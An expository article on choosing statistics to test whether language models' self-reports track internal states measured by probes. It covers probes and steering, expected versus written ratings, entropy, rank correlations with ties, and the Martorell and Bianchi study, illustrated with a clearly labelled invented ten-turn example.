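# Choosing a statistic to show that a language model's outputs track its internal states

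## What it means to say that an output tracks an internal state

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The model writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the computation again. Users and researchers can ask a model how sure it is of an answer, how it reached that answer or what mood it is in. It will usually reply, because its training text contains many examples of people answering such questions, but the reply may not correspond to anything inside the network. To test whether it does, researchers measure something inside the network, turn the reply into a number and compute a statistic that relates the two. They use several such statistics, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

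### Activations, probes and steering

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer adds to in turn. Even in a small model, this vector has a few thousand entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

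A model that answers a question with the digit 7 has also computed a probability for every other digit. The expected rating is the average of the digits 0 to 9, each weighted by its probability. If the model puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 6, it writes 7 under greedy decoding, but its expected rating is 6.6.

Nobody can read a mood off a few thousand raw activations, so researchers fit a probe, a direction (or a small classifier) meant to pick out one property. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, took the residual stream while a model processed a sentence, averaged it over the tokens and projected the average onto a chosen direction. For an averaged vector h and a direction v of length one, the projection is the dot product

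s = v · h,

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. The result s is the probe score, and it is high when the activations point along v.

The researcher chooses how to obtain v. Ji-An and colleagues obtained one direction by logistic regression, training it to distinguish descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They obtained others by principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that a probe is for this reason an interpretation of the activations, fitted to data. Some internal quantities, such as the activation of a particular neuron, have an exact value that anyone with access to the network can look up, but a wellbeing score has no such value to calibrate against. When a study finds that ratings track "the model's wellbeing",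 it has compared them with the output of a probe, and a poor probe can make the tracking look stronger or weaker than it is.

Steering uses the same kind of direction to change the model's activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change, and observes how the output changes. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time.

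### Three variables and four claims

Three variables describe all of these experiments: the input text X, the internal quantity of interest S (usually a probe score), and the output R, expressed as a number. For example, when a model rates its own mood, X is the conversation up to and including the question, S is the score on a wellbeing probe, and R is the rating. Such a rating is called a self-report.

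A researcher who collects many pairs of S and R can compute a correlation from them, and it is tempting to let that one number carry any of four claims:

1. *Covariation*: R varies with S.
2. *Privileged access*: R varies with S beyond what X reveals.
3. *Causal dependence*: changing S changes R.
4. *Specificity*: R reflects S and not some other state.

Covariation is the easiest to obtain, because the network computes both S and R from X. A cheerful conversation may raise the wellbeing score, but anyone could also guess a high rating from its cheerful words. Privileged access requires more than covariation. A fixed network always computes the same activations from the same text, so an observer with unlimited computation could recover S from X. What the text "reveals" must therefore mean what an observer could work out from it with limited effort.

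Even very strong covariation does not establish causal dependence. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to report how active one of its own neurons was at a given token. On new text, its reports correlated highly with the true activations. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activation while the model ran and checked whether the reports followed the new value. For neurons in an early layer, at tokens close to the question, the reports often followed it, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, at tokens other than the last, the correlation fell to chance. In those cases the model had learned to predict the neuron's activation from other signals that usually accompany it.

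Tang and colleagues note that a model might also show the opposite pattern, reporting overwritten values well and natural ones badly. In that case, it is detecting the disturbance rather than reading the signal. They accept a report as faithful only if it passes both tests.

Intervening on S may not settle the causal question either, because an intervention can produce an accurate report by a route that never passes through the state (Morris and Plunkett, 2025, *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*). Suppose that researchers train a model to take risks, and the model afterwards describes itself as risk-seeking. The training may have produced the preference and, separately, a stored fact about having it. If the preference vanished, the model would still report it from the stored fact. Likewise, adding a "bread" vector to the activations may lead a model to report that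 it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread. Morris and Plunkett conclude that such tests are only as good as the intervention is precise. That seems right, particularly for steering, where the added vector can have many downstream effects besides the one the researcher intended.

Specificity can fail even where the other three claims hold. For example, pushing a model towards "happy" might raise its wellbeing rating, but raise its ratings of interest and focus by just as much, because the push makes every favourable-sounding answer more likely. S would then have a real effect on R, but nobody should read R as a measurement of wellbeing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the general point about content in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that a state is not about another state merely because the two covary.

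### A causal definition of introspection

Much of the literature discusses these claims under the heading of introspection, and much of the disagreement is about which of them the word should require. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) offer a deliberately lightweight definition. They count a model's report about its own inner workings as introspection if the report is correct and a causal process leads to it from the state or mechanism it describes. The definition does not require the model to be conscious or to know its states in a direct way that is unavailable to others.

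Comșa and Shanahan apply this criterion to two cases. In one, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They judge that the report imitates what human writers say about their work and has no relevant causal link to how the model produced the poem, so it fails the criterion.

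The other case concerns the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. A model has no direct access to this setting, but it can read the text it has just written and infer from how wild or tame the text is whether the temperature is high or low. Since the temperature shaped the text and the text shapes the answer, a causal chain runs from the setting to the report, and Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate as a minimal example of introspection. The estimates were not reliable. When asked directly, the model mostly denied having a temperature. When the prompt stated that it had one, the model answered correctly at a low setting and failed at a high one.

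Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too broad. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report correctly whether they have a fever, and a causal process links the fever to the report, but few people would call this introspection. Anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would therefore add privileged access to the definition.

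They also reran the temperature task on four other models, varying the kind of sentence the model had to write first. Every model nearly always judged its temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one. This weakens the temperature example even under the lightweight definition, because the reports depended far more on the style of the sentence than on the actual temperature.

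Lindsey's definition is stricter still, and has four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it causally depends on the state and would have been different if the state had been different. The state's influence must stay inside the network and not run through text the model has already written, which excludes the temperature estimate. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it puts that fact into words. Lindsey illustrates this last condition with a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins its sentence as usual and ends it with "love", without having first represented anything about itself. Lindsey does not demonstrate this condition directly, and no statistic computed on pairs of S and R could do so.

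Both definitions require accuracy, which is hard to apply to ratings. Tang and colleagues could check a reported activation against the real one, but a wellbeing rating of 7 can't be checked this way because nothing determines which probe score should correspond to a 7. In practice, researchers require only that higher probe scores go with higher ratings, which is why the field relies so heavily on measures of association.

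### The Martorell and Bianchi study

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) runs into nearly every difficulty in choosing such a measure. Its arXiv entry has two versions, one from March 2026 and a rewritten one that was online by October 2026. The two versions share a basic design but reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's ratings are a usable measure of its states.

The model under study plays the assistant in ten-turn conversations. In the March version, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the user, and the main experiments use 40 conversations with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, giving 400 observations per concept. The rewritten version covers eight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

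There are four concepts, each with two poles: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (impulsive to planning). To build a probe, Martorell and Bianchi gave the model 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as a request to explain photosynthesis. The model answered them under one instruction that induced the positive pole and again under another that induced the negative pole. At each layer they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers, subtracted the negative average from the positive one and scaled the difference to length one:

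v = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

They then searched the middle 60% of the layers for the one where the probe best separated the two poles on texts held back for the purpose, and took the score from that layer and its two neighbours on either side. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the poles lay between 1.7 and 3.6 standard deviations apart. That is a clear separation, but the texts were meant to represent the two poles. It is harder to know how well the same direction works in an ordinary conversation, where nobody has told the model to be sad.

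At each turn, the researchers append a question asking the model to rate its current state on one of the concepts from 0 to 9. They record the digit it writes and the expected rating. They take the probe score from the assistant's preceding response, so the question cannot have influenced it. The rewritten version compares this prior reading with a post reading, taken after the question.

Martorell and Bianchi use steering to test for causation. In the March version, they add each concept's direction at five strengths, from −4 to +4, spread over the probe's five layers, and check whether the rating moves the expected way. Following Comșa and Shanahan, they define introspection as a monotonic relation between score and rating (higher scores go with higher ratings, whether or not along a straight line) and also require that steering shift the rating. In the rewritten version, they also test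 specificity by comparing each rating with the probes for the other three concepts and by asking the model to rate the user's state instead of its own.

### A ten-turn example

The conversation and numbers in this example are invented to show what such data look like, and there are few enough numbers to check by hand. The probe scores are on an arbitrary scale, and each expected rating appears with the digit the model wrote.

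| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe score (S) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Expected rating (R) | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Written digit (R) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The probe score rises at every turn. The expected rating also rises, apart from small dips at turns 3, 6 and 9, but spans only one point of a nine-point scale. The written digit stays at 7 until the last turn. An output is collapsed if it takes only one or a few values whatever the internal state. The written digit is collapsed here, although it comes from the same probabilities that yield ten different expected ratings.

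The probe score in this example also equals the turn number, so someone who counted the turns without seeing any activations could predict the ratings exactly as well as someone with the probe.

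## Turning the output into a number

Before computing any statistic on data like those in the ten-turn example, a researcher has to choose either the written digit or the expected rating as the model's rating.

### Three readings of one answer

Researchers turn a model's token probabilities into a rating in three ways. They can take the most probable digit, as greedy decoding does, or sample one, as most chatbots do. Or they can calculate the expected rating.

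The calculation needs some bookkeeping, because more than one token can stand for the same digit. Many vocabularies contain both "7" and "7" with a space in front. Martorell and Bianchi therefore pool the variants of each digit and then rescale the results so that the ten digits together have a probability of one. If q(d) is the summed probability of all tokens that read as the digit d, then

P(d) = q(d) / [q(0) + q(1) + … + q(9)]

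R = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9).

Suppose a model gives 48% to "7", 6% to "7" with a space, 27% to "6", 9% to "8" and the remaining 10% to words such as "I", which might begin an explanation or a refusal. Pooling the two forms of 7 gives 54% for 7, 27% for 6 and 9% for 8. Dividing each by their sum, 90%, gives 60%, 30% and 10%, so the expected rating is 4.2 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 6.8. The most probable digit is 7. A sampled digit would be 7 in six cases out of ten, 6 in three and 8 in one.

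The rescaling hides the 10% chance that the model would not have given a number. This hardly matters in the rewritten version of the Martorell and Bianchi study, where the digits held 99.9% of the probability on average and never less than 72%. But a model that nearly always declined to rate itself would still get an expected rating, calculated from the small probability left for digits, so the digits' total share is worth reporting.

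The sampling temperature also affects the result, since it divides the logits before the softmax. Zawistowski (2024), in *Unused Information in Token Probability Distribution of Generative LLM*, had a model grade summaries on a five-point scale and found that it put nearly 100% of the probability on one grade. Zawistowski then calculated the expected grade at a temperature of 10 to bring out the differences among the other grades. If a model puts 99% on grade 4 and splits the rest evenly among the other four grades, the expected grade is 3.99 at a temperature of 1 and 3.14 at a temperature of 10. Two summaries may keep the same order at the higher temperature, but their expected grades then depend mostly on the temperature.

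### Entropy as a check for collapse

Shannon entropy measures how widely a set of outputs spreads over its possible values. If a share pᵢ of the outputs falls in category i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of an output is zero if the output is constant. For n categories, its maximum is log₂ n, reached when all of them are equally common. The written digits in the ten-turn example, nine 7s and one 8, have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so digits with this distribution can carry at most 0.47 bits of information about any internal state.

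In the March version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi found a similar collapse. At a given turn, the most probable digit took an average of 1.1 to 3.9 distinct values across the 40 conversations, depending on the concept, and its entropy was 0.03 to 1.10 bits. For focus and impulsivity, the model gave the same digit in all 40 conversations at most turns. The expected rating had an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits, so it appears to recover a lot of lost information.

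Part of that recovery comes from how the values are binned. Ten categories allow at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so a value of 3.7 requires at least 13 bins. A continuous number has no single entropy, because the result depends on how finely the scale is divided. If each of the ten expected ratings in the ten-turn example counts as its own category, their entropy is 3.32 bits. Rounding them to whole numbers gives nine 7s and one 8, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, the same as for the written digits.

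The rewritten version compares the three readings of 32,000 answers more fairly by sorting them all into the same ten bins. The entropy is 0.53–1.06 bits for the most probable digit, 0.85–1.54 for the expected rating and 0.87–1.69 for the sampled digit. By this measure, the expected rating is no more spread out than a sampled digit, but it correlates more strongly with the probe. For wellbeing, its Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation computed on ranks) with the probe reading taken after the question was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for the sampled digit.

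Sampled digits can vary more and still correlate less because much of their variation is chance. Their variance is the sum of the variance of the expected rating across turns and the average variance of the random draw within a turn. In the ten-turn example, the first part is 0.092. If every answer splits its probability between two neighbouring digits, the second part is 0.164, so only 36% of the variance of the sampled digits comes from differences between turns. Since the draws are independent of the probe score, sampling multiplies any Pearson correlation with it by √0.36 = 0.6. The March data suggest that the real proportion can be even lower, since the expected rating rose by only 0.02 to 0.27 points for each extra point in the sampled digit.

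High entropy doesn't prove that a reading is good, since a random number generator would score highest. The measure is more useful when entropy is low, because that rules the reading out.

How the rating is read can also change a study's findings. In the March version, the wellbeing rating rose over the ten turns when measured by the expected rating or the most probable digit, but sampled digits showed no detectable change. For impulsivity, the expected rating fell slightly but reliably, by 0.013 points per turn, while neither the most probable digit nor the sampled digits showed a trend.

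### What the expected rating measures

The expected rating describes the distribution from which the model's answer comes. Users never see it, so a study that finds it coupled to a probe score has not shown that anyone could learn the model's state by asking. The logits are computed from the activations at the last position, which makes the expected rating resemble a second probe whose direction comes from the model's output layer. This resemblance matters especially for post readings, which come from the same position. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that such a reading may partly capture the rating the model is about to give. The written digit is the right quantity for testing whether users can rely on a model's answers, while the expected rating suits the narrower question of whether the state influences the output at all.

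Work on language models as judges of text quality, where human preferences provide an outside standard, gives good evidence that the fractions carry information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most probable score, and the mean agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the gain came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored two responses from 1 to 9, its most probable scores were equal in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the response that people preferred still had the higher mean 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wellbeing has no outside standard, so nobody can check whether 6.8 is a more accurate rating than 7, only whether the mean correlates better with something else.

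Wang and colleagues also found that the advantage shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning first. For GPT-4o scoring single responses, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After the reasoning, most of the probability is concentrated around one score, so the mean is close to the written digit. Martorell and Bianchi ask for a number without reasoning, and their expected ratings might be much less informative for a model that reasons before it answers. Even without reasoning, the expected rating does not always help. In the March version, Gemma 3 4B's expected ratings still bunched around whole numbers.

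A mean also loses information. *TrustJudge* (2025) justifies the expected score by pointing out that two distributions can share a most probable score and still have different means. Two distributions can also share a mean and have different most probable scores. A model that is certain of 5 has an expected rating of 5, but so does a model that puts half its probability on 2 and half on 8 and would never write a 5. Two peaks are plausible for questions about feelings, because a model might either deny having any and answer 0 or reply in a friendly tone and answer 8. The expected rating could then rise because the friendly reply had become more likely, even if the model did not represent itself as any happier. Reporting the standard deviation of each distribution alongside its mean would expose such cases.

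Calculating the expected rating requires token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most deployed models do not provide them. The average of many digits sampled at temperature 1 approaches the expected rating, but it converges slowly. In the ten-turn example, 25 samples per turn would leave a standard error of about 0.08 points, which is large because the expected rating often changes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points from one turn to the next.

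### Clustering in confidence ratings

Like mood ratings, confidence ratings can also collapse onto a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its total. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the entropy of their ratings was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, out of a possible 6.66. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100% on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

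The preference for round numbers is already present in the token probabilities. In two of the models, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability assigned to the five most likely tokens. An expected confidence calculated from these probabilities would vary more smoothly than the written number, but it would still be an average over a few round numbers.

Changing the scale helps somewhat. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's ability at the task. By this measure, a scale from 0 to 20 beat the standard scale in all six models and in a seventh added as a check, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92). It also beat a scale from 0 to 10, the closest to the 0 to 9 scale that Martorell and Bianchi use. A scale from 0 to 9 is more practical in one way, because each answer is a single token. If a model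 writes 85 as two tokens, computing an expected rating requires combining the probabilities of both steps.

Ratings in one format may correlate only weakly with ratings in another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.126 between confidence ratings from two prompt formats, below the minimum of 0.60 it had set for treating confidence as a stable property of the model. A coupling between a rating and a probe score is therefore evidence only about the question and scale used, until someone repeats the result with others.

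*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes screening ratings for collapse before computing anything else. The check rejects a set of ratings if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of the scale's midpoint. The written digits in the ten-turn example fail on both counts. So did at least five of the seven small models that Cacioli tested on 524 trivia questions, and further criteria ruled out the rest. On average, the models gave at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of the questions.

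Without the screen, these ratings might have seemed weak but usable. The probability that a right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was between 0.53 and 0.68, a little better than chance. Cacioli attributes this to the few answers rated below the ceiling. Tied values cause a similar problem for rank correlations.

### A collapsed report and an absent state

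Cacioli explicitly rejects the inference that a model has nothing to report if its rating is constant, noting that the average confidence of the seven models still correlated with question difficulty at 0.50. Because that average is made of stated ratings, the correlation shows that some internal information reaches the ratings, but not how much the models have.

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a question together with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose a confidence category. Steering the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model states its confidence, raised or lowered the rating. When they copied activations at that position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. The activations there also predicted the rating better than the answer's token probabilities did.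 This model used both ends of the confidence scale, so its reports had not collapsed, but the experiment shows that a confidence state can exist before the model states it.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a more striking gap. Ding and Zhang gave eight models 80 questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense recovered the correct answer from the activations at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, no better than chance.

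An expected value would not have closed this gap, because the model often gave the wrong yes/no answer a high probability, and rescaling the probabilities barely helped. Changing the form of the answer helped more. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B, but only 26.3% of the time when it was asked the ordinary yes/no question. A researcher who saw only the yes/no answers would have wrongly concluded that the model had not followed the evidence.

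The size of the gap is less certain. Ding and Zhang concede that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, so the probe may have picked up some of the wording. They built stricter question sets to exclude this, but Qwen2.5-14B also answered those correctly in words, so there was no gap to explain. It is also unclear whether the models use the information the probe detects. Shifting the activations along the probed direction changed yes/no accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation vector at one late layer with the one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but a whole vector carries much more than the property the probe detects.

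## Correlation coefficients and tied values

Researchers can correlate the numerical answers with the probe scores using any of four common coefficients. All four range from −1 to 1, but they differ in which relationships give a value of 1 or −1 and in how they handle ties (observations with the same value). Answers written as digits produce so many ties that the choice of coefficient can change the conclusion about whether the outputs track the internal states.

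### Four coefficients

Pearson's correlation compares each value with the mean of its variable:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²].

Pearson's r equals 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. Since an expected rating must lie between 0 and 9, its relation to a probe score tends to flatten near the ends of the scale. r is then below 1 even if a higher score always comes with a higher rating. Outliers also affect r strongly. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) give an artificial dataset in which adding one extreme point produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82.

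Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, where tied observations each get the average of the ranks they occupy. If there are no ties, ρ equals 1 when a higher score always goes with a higher rating, whatever the shape of the curve. Martorell and Bianchi chose it because their definition of introspection requires only a monotonic relation. In the March version of their study, the correlation between probe score and expected rating over all 400 observations was 0.40 for focus, 0.51 for impulsivity, 0.68 for wellbeing and 0.76 for interest. When they replaced the probes with random directions, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.17.

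The other two coefficients, Kendall's tau-b and Goodman–Kruskal gamma, count pairs of observations. A pair of turns is concordant if the turn with the higher probe score also has the higher rating, and discordant if it has the lower one. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T_S the number of pairs tied only on the probe score and T_R the number tied only on the rating. Then

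tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_S)(C + D + T_R)]

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

An older version, tau-a, divides C − D by the total number of pairs. All three statistics assume only that the values have an order, and they give the same value when there are no ties.

The ten-turn example has 45 pairs. With expected ratings, 42 are concordant and 3 are discordant, one for each small dip. With written digits, only the 9 pairs that include turn 10 have different ratings. All 9 are concordant, and the other 36 are tied.

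| Coefficient | Expected rating | Written digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson's r | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Formulas for Spearman's ρ also differ in how they handle ties. Many textbooks give the shortcut 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between an observation's two ranks. This shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. On the written digits it gives 0.64. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, distinguish an uncorrected ρ, which would be 0.27 here, from a tie-corrected version, which they call grade correlation. The 0.52 in the table is the corrected version.

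### What a zero leaves open

If a probe score and a rating are independent, all of these coefficients are zero in the population, but a coefficient of zero does not imply independence. A Pearson correlation of zero rules out only an overall linear trend. A rank coefficient of zero means that neither a rising nor a falling tendency predominates. Suppose a model rates its mood 8 when its wellbeing score is very high, 6 when the score is average, and 8 when the score is very low, because it was trained to be polite. If the scores are symmetric around the average, every coefficient in the table is zero, even though the score completely determines the rating.

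A sample value near zero may also be imprecise. Pohle and colleagues show that if the variables are independent, the tie-corrected Spearman correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, with or without ties. For 40 conversations, that is 0.16. At the first turn, Martorell and Bianchi found a correlation of 0.26 for focus, with a p-value of 0.11. This result is compatible with both no relation and a correlation of 0.5. The formula assumes that observations are independent, so it doesn't apply to successive turns of one conversation.

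### Ties and ceilings

The written digits in the ten-turn example never contradict the probe, and yet their Spearman correlation is 0.52. No arrangement of these digits could do better. With nine 7s and one 8, the only thing that can vary is the turn on which the 8 falls. If it falls on turn k, both Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ equal

(k − 5.5) / √(82.5 × 0.9) = (k − 5.5) / 8.62,

where 82.5 and 0.9 are the sums of squared deviations of the probe scores and the digits. The largest possible value comes from k = 10, and it is 4.5/8.62 = 0.52.

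A general formula for the ceiling follows from a result that Pohle and colleagues use. Ties shrink the variance of the ranks by a factor of 1 − Σpᵢ³, where pᵢ is the share of observations with the i-th value and Σpᵢ³ is the chance that three randomly chosen observations all have the same value. If the probe scores have no ties and the order is perfect, the largest possible Spearman correlation in a large sample is

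ρ_max = √(1 − Σpᵢ³).

For an output that uses only two digits, with shares p and q, this simplifies to √(3pq).

| Share of the more common digit | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest possible Spearman correlation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

*Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that, for this reason, the value of a correlation alone can mislead. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.50 for wellbeing, where the model splits its answers evenly between two digits, and 0.35 for focus, where 95% of the answers are the same digit. Wellbeing seems to have the stronger coupling, but its correlation is only 58% of its possible maximum, while the correlation for focus is 93% of its own. Researchers who correlate written digits with another variable should therefore report the distribution of the digits, so that readers can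 calculate the maximum.

Tau-b also has a ceiling below 1, despite its correction for ties. Gamma has no such ceiling, so Pohle and colleagues prefer it to tau-b. Psychologists have long used gamma to measure whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, partly because it can nearly always reach 1.

Gamma removes the ceiling, but as a result it can rise when information is lost. In the ten-turn example it rises from 0.87 to 1 when the digits replace the expected ratings, because rounding turns all three discordant pairs into ties. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show the same effect with a hypothetical person who predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they are to remember each of 50 word pairs. Gamma is 0.904 when the predictions are sorted into ten bins, 0.915 with five bins, and 0.932 with two.

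The area under an ROC curve, which is the probability that a right answer outranks a wrong one, instead counts a tie between a remembered and a forgotten pair as half right. Converted to gamma's scale, it gives 0.88, 0.86 and 0.68 for the same data, so coarser ratings now lower the score. Gamma has another weakness, which it shares with phi (Pearson's r for two yes/no variables). *How to measure metacognition* points out that both shift with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Models that answer 7 to almost everything have an extreme form of this tendency.

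Gamma is still useful for judging whether the model orders turns correctly when it gives them different ratings. But in the ten-turn example, gamma uses only 9 of the 45 pairs, and all 9 include the same answer. A random shuffle of the digits would put the 8 on turn 10 one time in ten, so even a gamma of 1 is weak evidence here. A study that reports gamma should also report the share of pairs without ties.

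### Undefined coefficients

If the model writes 7 at all ten turns, the four main coefficients are undefined because each formula becomes 0/0. Tau-a is zero instead, because it divides by the number of pairs. Constant ratings are common in practice. In the March version of the Martorell and Bianchi study, the most probable digit was the same in all 40 conversations at seven of the ten turns for focus and eight of the ten for impulsivity. Correlating those digits with the probe turn by turn would have been possible at only three turns for focus and two for impulsivity.

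Researchers often compute a coefficient for each conversation, turn or person and then average the results, dropping the undefined ones. *The Relationship between Dispositional Mindfulness and Relative Accuracy of Judgments of Learning*, a study of human memory predictions, excluded five participants because gamma was undefined for more than three of their six word lists. These exclusions can't have mattered much, since 198 participants remained, but exclusions matter a lot when most cases are undefined.

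Dropping conversations with no defined coefficient usually biases the average upwards. A written digit changes only if the model's preference shifts enough to make another digit the most probable, which is more likely in conversations where the internal state moved a lot. Those conversations also tend to have higher correlations. Deutsch and colleagues showed this problem with automatic metrics that score machine translations. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, many source sentences had identical scores for all their translations, so their coefficients were undefined. The average tau-b over the remaining sentences rose substantially, although the rounded scores contained less information.

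Counting undefined cases as zero creates a different bias. Suppose the digit never changes in six of ten conversations and the correlation is 0.5 in the other four. Dropping the six gives an average of 0.5, and counting them as zero gives 0.2. The lower figure is reasonable as a measure of how much a user could learn from the digits, since a constant digit doesn't help the user follow the state. It is too low as an estimate of how strongly the state influences the output, because the expected rating may have followed the state in all ten conversations. Deutsch and colleagues also object that counting these cases as zero penalises constant scores even when they are correct. For example, a steady 7 is correct if the model's state hardly changed during the conversation.

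They propose replacing the coefficient with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that are either in the right order or tied on both variables, which always has a value. In the ten-turn example, it is 0.93 for the expected ratings and 0.20 for the written digits. Probe scores are almost never exactly equal, though, so researchers would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as tied. If the threshold were wide enough to make every pair of scores a tie, a constant rating would have an accuracy of 100%. For self-reports, it seems better to use the expected rating where token probabilities are available. Otherwise, a study can report the number of undefined cases and the average under both treatments.

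### Range restriction and measurement error

A correlation also depends on how much the internal state varies in the sample. In the ten-turn example, the Spearman correlation between probe score and expected rating is 0.96 over all the turns but 0.80 over turns 4 to 7. The model reports its state in the same way throughout, but the dips matter more when the scores cover a shorter range. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the relation is linear with constant noise, and the standard deviation of the probe score changes by a factor u, a correlation of r becomes

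r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.70 into 0.44.

Correlation depends on the range of the values, which complicates comparisons between concepts. In the March version, interest had the highest correlation and focus the lowest, but interest also changed more over the ten turns, both in the probe scores and in the ratings. Some of the difference in correlation may come from this wider range rather than from better reports. The conversations were about everyday matters such as meal planning and sleep, and a model's wellbeing score would probably vary more in a sample that included insults and bad news. Steering also widens the range, so a study that pools steered and unsteered runs will usually find a higher correlation than one that uses ordinary conversations. Reporting the standard deviation of the probe score and the slope of the rating on it lets readers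 see such differences.

Measurement error lowers correlations as well. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that does not come from random error. If the errors in the probe score and the rating are independent of each other and of the true values, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of S × reliability of R).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.80, half of the variance in the probe score is noise, and the expected rating has a reliability of 0.90. The observed correlation is then 0.80 × √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.54. Even a model that reported its state perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.67 with this probe. In the previous section, sampling digits reduced the correlation to 0.6 times its original value through the same effect, because the sampled digit had a reliability of 0.36.

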